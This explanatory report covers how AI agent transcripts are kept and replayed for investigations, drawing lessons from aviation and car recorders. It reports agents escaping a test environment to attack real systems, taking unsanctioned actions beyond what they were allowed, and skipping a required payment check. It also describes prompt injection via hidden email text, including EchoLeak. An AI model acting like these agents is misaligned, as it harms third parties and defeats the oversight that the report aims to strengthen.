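# Keeping and replaying AI agent transcripts for regulatory inquiry

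## What is an agent transcript, and what would an investigator ask of it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service. An agent transcript is the ordered record of one run. It contains the agent's starting instructions, the material it read, the actions it took, the result of each action and, where the operator keeps it, the reasoning the agent wrote along the way. Developers use transcripts to test and debug their agents. Investigators want them because often nobody was watching when an agent did harm, and the transcript may be the only detailed account of how the harm happened.

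The matter became pressing in the second half of 2026. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By late November, California had sued OpenAI and Arizona had opened a criminal investigation. Even then, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

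### One run, step by step

This report will return to an invented case, the purchasing agent. A manufacturer lets an agent pay its suppliers. To prevent a common fraud, company policy says that when a supplier's bank details change, someone must call the supplier on the number already on file before any money moves. One morning the agent reads an emailed invoice for 48,000 euros that gives a new bank account. The agent pays it without anyone calling the supplier, and the supplier later reports that it never changed banks.

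An agent is built around a model, a program trained on large amounts of text that takes text in and produces text. A model cannot open a mailbox or send money by itself. The ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, does that. Many engineers call this software the harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model working together. Anyone who investigates an agent is also investigating both together.

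The run begins when the scaffold assembles the model's first input from the system prompt (standing text on the agent's role and rules, here including the payment policy), a user's request to process the morning's invoices, and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to fetch unread mail. The scaffold carries out the request and feeds the emails back to the model as new input. Before its next step, the model may write a chain of thought, which is working text about what it has found and what to do next. A second tool call looks up the supplier, and a third pays 48,000 euros into the account on the invoice. The payment service returns a confirmation, and the model tells the user that it has paid. The model also had a tool for asking a clerk to make the call-back, but the run contains no call to it.

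A transcript is the record of all of this in order. Some engineers call it a trace or trajectory. Definitions agree on most of the contents. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. NIST, the US standards institute, has a similar list for the transcripts that its analysis tool passes to reviewer models. Neither names the chain of thought as a separate item. Anthropic's definition does include reasoning, as does *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a companion piece by AISI researchers. The difference matters because a company could hand over a "transcript" without the reasoning and still be using the word in a recognised sense.

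"Log" is a broader term for any time-stamped record that a system writes. The mail server, the payment service and the bank each keep one. These logs matter because the agent's closing message may not match what happened. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the purchasing agent, the bank's ledger shows where the money went.

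Transcripts are also long, so an investigator who obtains one still has to find the relevant passages. AISI ran agents built on nine models through 71 hacking exercises and collected 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel.

### Who wants the record

A safety investigation, on the model used in aviation, looks for causes so that the same thing does not happen again. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, an investigation's only objective is prevention, not blame or liability. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adds that any proceedings about blame must be separate. A British statutory order sets the same single objective in its article *Purpose of the investigation of accidents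 and incidents*. In the purchasing case, a safety investigator would want to know whether the next invoice with a new bank account will go through in the same way.

The nearest equivalents for AI agents depend largely on consent. For instance, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a research group that tests AI models, for an independent investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems.

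In an enforcement inquiry, a regulator investigates whether a company broke a rule or misled the public, and it can compel answers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun an industry-wide inquiry. According to Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic*, a Romanian report that relays Reuters, the commission is preparing formal demands for information and intends to make executives testify. A regulator looking at the purchasing agent would care more about what the vendor had promised than about the one payment. For example, it would ask whether the vendor had advertised a payment check that the agent could skip.

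Lawsuits and prosecutions are about who must answer for the harm. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes California's suit as the first by a state over the agents' attacks. California wants a court order that would make OpenAI test its models safely and pay for its violations. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office's allegation that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", which is a claim about what people at the company knew. Arizona is criminally investigating the suspected infiltration of banks by agents, although Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) cautions that charges need not follow. In the purchasing case, a civil court would have to decide who bears the loss of 48,000 euros, while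 a prosecutor would look for a person who meant to steal the money.

Aviation keeps inquiries into cause separate from inquiries into blame, but with AI agents the two have already overlapped. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena the same month and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the suit by citing the company's technical report and the independent report it had commissioned, so documents about causes became part of a defence against blame. Mediafax lists METR, the outside investigator, among the organisations within the FTC's inquiry.

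This mixing gives a company a reason to be less candid, because its account may be used as evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from documenting and sharing what went wrong. Relying on voluntary cooperation also has a drawback, since the company chooses what outsiders see. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. According to the complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and some redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively, and no court has tested the allegation.

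### What happened, in what order, on whose instruction, and why

Investigators on every track put these four questions, and the questions get harder as they go.

An investigator can establish what happened mostly from tool calls, their results and outside logs. In August 2026 AISI reported that in 10 of its 122 test runs of one cybersecurity challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. An inquiry can make findings like these without a theory of why the agent acted as it did.

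The order of events matters because a cause must come before its effect. Suppose the purchasing agent's transcript contains a message from a manager saying that the supplier has already confirmed the new account. The message may explain the payment if it arrived first, but if it arrived ten minutes afterwards, it looks more like an attempt to cover up what happened.

It is harder to tell whose instruction an agent acted on than it would be with an employee, because the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email all reach the model as input. The distinction matters to lawyers. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*, a legal commentary, expects emerging disputes to depend on how organisations establish authority, attribution, accountability and evidence. Without a transcript, investigators may not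 even be able to identify the agent. Transluce, a research group that studies agent activity on the public internet, recorded "Model and operator unknown" in its *Incident Investigations* series for an October 2026 case about automated searches of historical newspapers.

An investigator would also ask why the agent acted as it did. AISI began its work on transcripts after observing that pass rates measure how often agents fail but not why. An agent may have refused the task, struggled with a tool, or given up. The reason can take much longer to find than the event. When AISI disclosed its incident on 4 August, it could not yet establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, as Mondaq's commentary notes. On 23 October, eleven weeks later, AISI published its examination of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Early explanations can also be too confident. In July, Anthropic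 announced that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

For the purchasing agent, four explanations compete.

1. A user told it to. A manager in a hurry, or an employee working with the fraudster, wrote that the agent should pay without the call.
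2. The email contained a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. A line in white type on a white background might have announced that the call-back was already complete.
3. It misread the policy, for example by taking the rule to cover new suppliers only.
4. It skipped the check knowingly. The rule was in its input, it had the rule right, and it paid anyway. (What "knowingly" could mean for a machine is a question for the later discussion of intent.)

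All four explanations fit the same list of actions: the agent fetched the mail, looked up the supplier, paid, and never asked for a call. An investigator therefore cannot tell them apart from a record of tool calls alone. A complete record of the agent's inputs should contain the text of any user's order or prompt injection, though finding a suspicious sentence does not prove that it caused the payment. Misreading and knowing disregard are much harder to distinguish, because the inputs and actions could be identical in both cases. The difference lies in what happened between reading and paying, and the chain of thought is the only part of the transcript that even appears to describe that.

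### Three groups of causes

Each of these explanations has earlier causes, so an investigator who settles on one has only part of the answer. Ezell and colleagues set out a scheme for finding those causes. It borrows from human-factors methods, used in aviation and elsewhere, which trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to an individual's slip.

System factors come from how developers built the agent, and they stay the same from one use to the next. In the scheme, these include training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompts and scaffolding. One of the scheme's examples is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to produce the fault, a kind of cause that no single transcript would record.

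Contextual factors are specific to the occasion. They are how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and whether they worked, and what information it received. Examples are a vague request, a temporarily unavailable tool, and a malicious email.

Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them among four functions: observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. The purchasing agent could have failed at any of the first three. It might have missed the line about call-backs, misunderstood it, or understood it but put finishing the task first. An action execution error would be, for example, sending a badly formed request for a call-back, missing the error message and carrying on. The transcript rules that out, because the run contains no such request.

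The groups are not rivals. System and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors, and a single incident will usually have entries under more than one heading. Applied to the invented case, the scheme might give this:

| Explanation | System factor | Contextual factor | Cognitive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user told it to | Nothing in the scaffold makes the check binding on users | A request that conflicts with the policy | Wrong priority between instructions, or none if users may waive the check |
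| Prompt injection | Scaffold lets hidden text through | Planted text in the email | Email content taken for an instruction |
| Misread policy | Loosely worded system prompt | No example of a changed account to go by | Wrong reading of the rule |
| Knowing skip | Training that rewarded finished tasks over obeyed rules | Pressure to clear the invoices by noon | Wrong priority between goals |

If the payment tool had refused to pay any changed account without a completed call-back on file, the 48,000 euros would not have been sent, whichever row gives the true explanation. A safety investigator could recommend that change on the first day. A court would still have to establish which explanation is true, because different people would be liable for the loss depending on whether it came from a manager's order, a stranger's trick or a vendor's careless training.

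Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, and that Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot give away confidential data. Public information was enough to fill in something under all three headings, but not to show whether Copilot had failed to tell the hidden commands from a trusted user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. This is nearly the same distinction as whether an agent misread a policy or knowingly skipped a step. Ezell and colleagues conclude that investigators would need detailed activity logs, reasoning traces and system documentation to determine which happened.

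Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean an observable flaw in an agent's outputs or behaviour. They do not assume that agents have human-like cognition, or that the four functions map neatly onto what happens inside a model. They use the categories to suggest hypotheses and to group similar failures. "Error" is also broader here than in ordinary speech, since it covers an agent that performs an undesirable task as well as one that performs the right task badly. Investigators would record a cognitive error both for an agent that misread the call-back rule and for one that understood it and paid anyway, but under different functions. Filing the purchasing agent under "decision-making" therefore describes a pattern in what it wrote and did, and a prosecutor would be mistaken to read the entry as a finding about a guilty mind.

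## How are aircraft recorded for accident investigation?

Airliners carry two recorders to help investigators find the causes of an accident. Over decades of using them, investigators have learned how a recorder can work perfectly and still provide no useful evidence.

### Two recorders and one clock

The flight data recorder logs measurements called parameters. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, states in *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* that a newly built aircraft must monitor at least 88 parameters, including time, altitude, airspeed and heading. Many aircraft log far more. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020) lists over 1,500 for new Boeing 737-800s and over 2,800 for the Airbus A380.

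The cockpit voice recorder stores sound on four channels. Three record sound from the microphones of the pilot, the co-pilot and any other crew member. The fourth records from an area microphone, usually mounted overhead between the two pilots, which picks up alarms, engine noise and the clicks of controls. Investigators can often use these sounds to work out engine speed or when a system failed.

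Neither device captures what a pilot saw or did in silence. The NTSB has long wanted cockpit cameras too. *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* argues that video would have been extremely helpful in determining what crews did in crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has not required cameras, citing privacy, security and cost. Investigators therefore have data on what the aircraft did, similar to a record of an agent's tool calls, but their evidence of why the crew did it comes largely from what the crew happened to say aloud, which is similar to an agent's chain of thought.

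Both recorders overwrite their oldest data once their memory is full. The data recorder holds at least the last 25 hours of operation, but for years the voice recorder had to hold only two hours.

The international standard, as summarised by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, requires a flight recorder's memory to survive a shock of 3,400 g, a fire of 1,100 °C for an hour and the water pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet for 30 days. A beacon transmits for 90 days after the recorder enters water. If the recorder is damaged, technicians repair the memory unit and mount it in an intact recorder of the same model. In the worst cases, they read each chip separately and need the manufacturer's software and information to reassemble the data.

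The NTSB convenes a committee to transcribe the sound recording, usually with members from the FAA, the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. Organisations that may later blame one another listen to the same recording and agree on one transcript. The committee finds the local time of a few events by matching them with time-coded air traffic control tapes, then uses those times to work out when everything else on the transcript happened. The data recorder also logs time, so investigators can align the transcript with its measurements. They can check the alignment using an alarm that appears on both recorders.

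In the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Group Chairman's Factual Report* on a crash off California, Brazy (2000) cautioned that a transcript could mislead if taken out of context and should not be the only source for conclusions.

### From 30 minutes to 25 hours

The first voice recorders, introduced in 1966, held 30 minutes of sound. The US minimum later rose to two hours. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains why two hours was still too short. A major crash usually cuts the electrical power, which stops the recording loop and preserves its contents. After a near miss, the aircraft lands safely and the recorder keeps running, so it can record over the incident.

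In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two waiting aircraft. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. Investigators still identified several safety problems, but they had no direct evidence of what the crew had perceived or how it had made decisions. In *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018), the NTSB called for 25-hour recorders on new and existing aircraft.

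In 2016, ICAO adopted a 25-hour standard for cockpit voice recorders on large commercial aircraft built from 2021. European law has the same weight limit and starting date. The United States followed with an act of Congress in 2024 and an FAA rule in February 2026. The table takes the European rule from the FAA's account of it, and the US dates from the FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. The US rows for new aircraft apply only to types that already had to carry a voice recorder.

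| Where | Aircraft | 25 hours required |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Over 27,000 kg | If built after 1 January 2021 |
| US | Airline aircraft, and transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| US | Other aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| US | Other aircraft under 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
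| US | Existing airline aircraft, and existing transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | By 16 May 2030 |

The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, and sometimes almost the same, so memory was no longer the obstacle to longer recordings. The agency estimated that equipment to retrofit some 23,000 existing aircraft would cost about $582 million, and partly for that reason it left retrofitting out of its own rule. Congress set the 2030 retrofit deadline directly.

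### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew turned back and landed safely, and nobody died. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the voice recorder was undamaged and technicians extracted its audio normally. But the recorder had kept running after the landing and had recorded over the emergency, so the audio began about 80 minutes after the blowout, when the aircraft had been on the ground for more than an hour.

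The airline's manual required crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible once the aircraft was secure. This crew did not pull it, and maintenance staff arrived too late to preserve the recording. The panel came off at 17:12, so a two-hour loop would still have held that moment if someone had cut the power by 19:12.

The flight data survived because the data recorder had a longer loop, which held about 68 hours. A quick access recorder, which airlines use for their own monitoring, provided nearly 32 more hours of data from overlapping flights. Boeing's engineers used its acceleration readings to estimate how a panel without its bolts could have crept upwards until it came free. The NTSB could therefore establish the cause of the blowout without the cockpit voice recording, but it could not explain why the captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly failed to reach each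 other over the interphone. Noise was one possible reason. If there was another, the remedy might have been new equipment, a new procedure or better training, and investigators could not tell which.

A paper record was also missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel, which meant removing four bolts. The company's process called for a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection afterwards. Nobody made one, so a longer recording loop would not have helped. None of the door-team staff on duty said they knew who had opened the panel.

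The accident was one of 22 investigations since October 2018 that the NTSB lists as harmed by overwritten audio. Ten of them were runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. In 2002, the agency had asked for checklists requiring crews to switch off the recorder after a reportable event. The FAA responded with advice to airlines, and more than twenty years later the NTSB was still asking for a requirement.

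Alaska Airlines has since made dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers, as well as pilots, responsible for preserving recordings. The NTSB thinks this arrangement would probably have saved the lost recording. It is arguably a more important change than the 25-hour loop, which gives people 23 more hours to act but still requires someone to act. Transportation Today's *NTSB recommends improved voice recorders for new aircraft* quotes the agency's 2018 warning that reporting an event late can also delay protecting its recordings.

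### Who may hear the recording

Annex 13, which limits safety investigations to prevention, also restricts the use of the evidence. Paragraph 5.12, as reproduced on the aviation reference site SKYbrary, bars the investigating state from releasing cockpit recordings or their transcripts for other purposes, unless a designated authority decides that disclosure outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation or future ones. According to ICAO workshop slides, the authority must also be satisfied that a material fact cannot be determined without the record. A litigant who could prove the same fact from flight data would thus have a weak claim to the audio. A Mondaq commentary describes broadly similar tests in European and British law.

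ICAO guidance attached to the Annex made an exception to this protection where circumstances suggested that someone had intended to cause damage or had known that damage would probably result. This exception matters in crashes that a pilot may have caused on purpose, which the later discussion of intent covers. The Annex also allows some publication. The Irish Times' *Use of air crash transcripts must be ‘pertinent’ to investigation* points out that an accident report may include the parts of a recording that bear on the analysis.

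The US rule on sound is stricter. Congress has barred the NTSB from releasing any part of a cockpit audio recording, so the agency publishes written transcripts of the relevant parts. Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the law to the 1988 crash of Delta flight 1141. Shortly before take-off, the crew had joked about the flight attendants' dating habits and said the jokes would be on the recorder if they crashed. The release of that audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline.

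The recorder belongs to the aircraft's owner or operator, but investigators, usually from the NTSB, take custody of it after an accident. When the FAA investigates alone, it takes possession of the recorder and returns it when the investigation ends. FAA regulations forbid the agency to use the recording to fine pilots or act against their licences. Those regulations do not bind the airline, and the FAA says it has no jurisdiction over what an owner does with the data.

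### The cockpit audio of UPS flight 2976

In May 2026 the NTSB unknowingly released cockpit audio from UPS flight 2976 in the form of spectrograms, which are images of the frequencies in a sound over time. The cargo aircraft had lost an engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, the previous November, and the crash killed 15 people. Its voice recorder had picked up a high-pitched ringing that investigators could not identify. Jalopnik's *Crashed UPS Plane's Flight Crew's Final Words Extracted From A PDF* describes how engineers recorded sounds in another aircraft of the same type and compared spectrograms to look for a match. The NTSB then put the spectrograms in its public docket of evidence in time for a hearing on 19 and 20 May.

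Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, suggested online that someone might be able to recover the sound from the images, and some of his followers tried. One, who says he knows nothing about audio, told Spokane Public Radio that it took him about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He did not post the result, but others posted theirs. *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* (Skores, 2026) reports that the clip covered the last 30 seconds of the flight.

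*NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the NTSB took its whole docket system offline the day after the hearing ended. This closed the public files of thousands of investigations. The agency restored most of them within about a week, including the UPS file, but kept 41 under review.

An NTSB spokesperson told Skores, "Nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture." Jalopnik objects that an algorithm for doing this dates from 1984. That is a fair point about the mathematics, and the agency should probably have asked a signal-processing specialist, but the work had since become much easier. The follower who needed ten minutes thought that a person writing the code by hand would take much longer. An organisation that publishes something derived from a protected record therefore has to consider how easily readers could reverse the process with current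 or future tools.

Written transcripts can also misrepresent a crew's tone. Manley, a pilot, found that the crew sounded much calmer in the audio than they had seemed in the transcript.

### The pilots' objection

When the FAA proposed the 25-hour rule for cockpit voice recorders, 37 commenters, including several pilots' unions, raised privacy concerns. A longer recording captures earlier flights unrelated to the accident, and pilots feared that employers, courts or prosecutors would listen to them. Some also argued that the rule could make flying less safe, because crews who expect their employers to listen may not speak up when they should. The Independent Pilots Association added that some countries already use cockpit recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13.

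In a principle quoted in *Protection of Safety Information Sources*, ICAO acknowledges that cockpit recording may seem an invasion of privacy that other professions do not face, and asks states to give the recordings enhanced protection.

The FAA replied that existing protections apply to a recording of any length, that it knew of no case in which it had misused one, and that the value to investigations outweighs the privacy concern. This answers the fear of misuse by the regulator but does much less about the fear of misuse by employers, since the FAA tells pilots to take that up with the airlines that own the recorders. The claim about self-censorship is harder to assess. Flight Safety Foundation reports that a Canadian judge found no evidentiary basis for the idea that disclosure would discourage talk in the cockpit. One ruling does not show that the effect is absent, but the unions' comments,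 as the FAA summarises them, contain no measurement of it.

### What carries over to software agents

Most harm by agents will resemble Alaska 1282 more than a crash, because nothing cuts the power and stops the recording. The purchasing agent pays its 48,000 euros and moves on to the next invoice, and the supplier may not complain for weeks. Its operator should therefore base the retention period on how long people take to notice harm, rather than on the length of a run. A retention period of 25 hours would be far too short.

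The operator also needs a trigger that suspends deletion, and it should not depend on the people handling the emergency. Alaska's pilots, for example, had just landed an aircraft with a hole in its side. In the purchasing case, a supplier's report of a missing payment could suspend deletion automatically. The trigger also needs protection, because a circuit breaker that can preserve a recording can also stop one from being made. The NTSB has asked for safeguards against deliberate or accidental deactivation of recorders.

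Separate records on a common clock are useful because one can survive when another is lost. In the Portland investigation, the flight data survived but the cockpit voice recording was lost. An agent's transcript, the payment service's log and the bank's ledger can back each other up in a similar way if their timestamps agree. At least one copy should be kept where neither a server failure nor the agent can erase it, which is the software equivalent of crash protection.

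Agent transcripts also raise privacy concerns, but the people they expose are mostly the customers, colleagues and strangers whose messages the agent read. Unlike pilots, these people have no union to negotiate for them. Companies would do well to decide who may see a transcript, and in what form, before an incident occurs.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on custody. An agent's operator usually holds the record itself, often on its own servers or a supplier's. No investigator takes possession of it, and no committee of rival parties agrees on the transcript. An operator that also decides what to record and what to hand over can shape the evidence at every stage, even without altering any of it.

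Software does have one large advantage over aircraft, because investigators can run an agent again from the same inputs. They can't repeat an accident flight, so the UPS investigators had to rely on sounds from another aircraft, and Boeing's engineers on a model of the forces on the missing panel. The manufacturer in the invented case could give the same invoice to the same model a hundred times and count how often it paid without asking for a call, if someone had kept the email, the system prompt, the tool results and access to that version of the model.

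## What do recorders in cars and records in finance add?

An airliner's voice recorder runs in a loop, so someone has to stop it to save the recording. A car's recorder saves data automatically when it detects a crash. Financial firms keep everything for years, so they don't need a trigger. The car and finance approaches both have gaps, and road transport also shows what can go wrong when the company under investigation holds the record.

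### What sets off a car's recorder

An event data recorder is a device or function, often part of the airbag controller, that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. US rules (Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations) standardise any recorder a carmaker fits but do not require carmakers to fit one. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, states in its rule *Event Data Recorders* (2024) that 99.5 per cent of cars and light vehicles from the 2021 model year had a compliant recorder.

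Part 563 distinguishes between capturing data and recording it. While the car is running, the device captures measurements such as speed, accelerator position and braking in temporary memory, where new readings continually replace old ones. It records them only if an event occurs, by copying them into memory that survives a loss of power. An event is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. Because a crash may cut off the battery, capacitors hold enough energy to finish the copying.

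When an airbag deploys in a crash, the car's recorder must lock the record so that nothing can overwrite it. If the memory is full when an event without an airbag deployment occurs, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the manufacturer either overwrite an earlier event of the same kind or not record the new one.

Since 2006, the rules have specified five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. Congress told NHTSA to find out whether that was enough, and the agency commissioned a study from Virginia Tech. Five seconds was too short to show when the driver began to steer away in 80 per cent of the rear-end crashes studied, 64 per cent of the intersection crashes and 88 per cent of the road departures. SAE, an engineering standards body, objected that some older recorders could not detect steering movements below 16 degrees. NHTSA accepted that smaller movements could matter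 but stood by the study. It chose 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, because that would cover drivers' actions before the crash in 90 per cent of the cases analysed. Intersection crashes account for much of the increase, since 12.3 seconds would have been enough for the other two types.

The longer recording needs only about 570 extra bytes for the three pre-crash measurements that every recorder must save. Manufacturers expected it to cost more than this suggests. General Motors, for example, records 46 measurements and would have preferred to sample them all at the same rate, and an industry group estimated an average cost of $5.40 per vehicle. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the requirement, which was due to apply from September 2027. Manufacturers must now fit recorders that meet the new standard in 25 per cent of the vehicles they build from 1 September 2028, and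 the share rises each year to 100 per cent from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and makers of altered or multi-stage vehicles until 2033.

### One crash that trips the trigger and one that does not

Suppose a driver goes through a red light and hits another car.

| Seconds before impact | What the driver does | 5-second recorder | 20-second recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Slows from 60 to 30 km/h as the light turns red | Lost | Saved |
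| 8 | Accelerates to 55 km/h | Lost | Saved |
| 4 | Holds 55 km/h | Saved | Saved |
| 1 | Brakes hard | Saved | Saved |
| 0 | Hits the other car; the airbag fires | Saved and locked | Saved and locked |

The shorter record shows a steady speed followed by late braking, which would fit a driver who never noticed the light. The longer one shows the driver slowing and then speeding up again, which makes that explanation less likely. It still does not show what the driver was thinking, or even the colour of the light, which investigators would have to get from the signal's records. The purchasing case involves a similar choice between explanations, since the agent may have misread the call-back rule or knowingly skipped it. In both cases the useful evidence may come well before the harmful act.

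Now suppose the same car, weighing 1,500 kg, hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h. A simple momentum calculation gives a loss of speed of about 1.9 km/h. Hard braking might take off another 4 km/h in 150 milliseconds, which leaves the total below the 8 km/h threshold. If no airbag fires, Part 563 does not require the device to save anything, even if the pedestrian dies, and new readings soon replace the old ones.

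In a comment on the 2024 rule, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, warned NHTSA about such collisions and proposed that the activation of automatic emergency braking also count as a trigger. NHTSA replied that changes to the trigger were outside the rule's scope.

The institute's proposal is a good model for agents because it ties the trigger to a sign of danger instead of the force of the impact. The purchasing agent's payment caused no error message or crash, so a trigger based on software failure would have missed it. A trigger set to the first payment into any changed bank account would have saved the full run, even if no one yet suspected fraud.

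### Recording who was driving

Part 563 does not require a recorder to show whether a person or an automated system was in control. The NTSB told NHTSA that investigators would need more data than the rule requires to understand crashes involving driver assistance, and NHTSA left the matter to a possible future rule.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the activated system is "in primary control of the vehicle", according to UNECE, the UN body that hosts the regulation. The regulation dates from June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. A car with such a system must have a separate log, called the data storage system for automated driving. The log gets a dated entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. It also records aborted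 lane changes, according to *UN R157*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

The log lists handovers and incidents but has no detailed trace of speed and braking, so it is not a substitute for crash data. The UN working group responsible for the log described its main purpose as monitoring the safety of automated driving and identifying when the system was in control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group accepted that others might use the data to decide liability but did not regard that as the primary goal.

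An agent's operator could keep a similar list of every approval, human takeover and change of permissions. If a clerk had clicked "approve" on the changed bank account, an investigator could find out who authorised the payment much faster from that list than by searching a long transcript.

### Cruise and the video that was meant to speak for itself

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too. Cruise later said that its car had classified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

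Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told regulators, and the firm's report is attached to a filing by Cruise (2024) with California's utilities commission. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors.

The car had recorded the accident well. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video, but it ended before the dragging. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, became available at 2:14 the next morning. The system notified nobody at Cruise until 6:28, because it waited for all the car's data to upload. By then, staff had drafted a statement for reporters that wrongly claimed the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

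More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video and, in the report's words, let the "video speak for itself", expecting officials to ask questions. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

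Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. NHTSA, for instance, had received the full video within hours of its meeting. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings. Fortune (2024) quotes the firm criticising a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and did not interview the regulators.

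Later in 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the utilities commission and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, which said the company's written crash reports had left out the dragging. The Justice Department was already investigating when Fortune (2024) covered the law firm's report in January. In November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal that deferred prosecution. That admission is hard to reconcile with the more charitable reading of the law firm's findings.

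Quinn Emanuel also found gaps in Cruise's records of its own conduct. A forensic review could not conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV. Access logs showed which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs that revealed the dragging. Companies that hold agent transcripts should therefore log who opens each one and exactly what they show investigators. They should also point regulators to the important passages, which are even easier to miss in a long transcript than in a 45-second video.

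### Tesla's crash data in the Benavides trial

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot driver assistance ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

The lawsuit went to trial in federal court in Miami in 2025, and part of the dispute concerned what had happened to the car's data. According to the plaintiffs' evidence, the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then removed its own link to the local copy. Tesla had said it could not find the data. A forensic expert for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer, including traces of the upload. Tesla's side conceded that the company had handled the matter badly but denied deliberately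 hiding anything.

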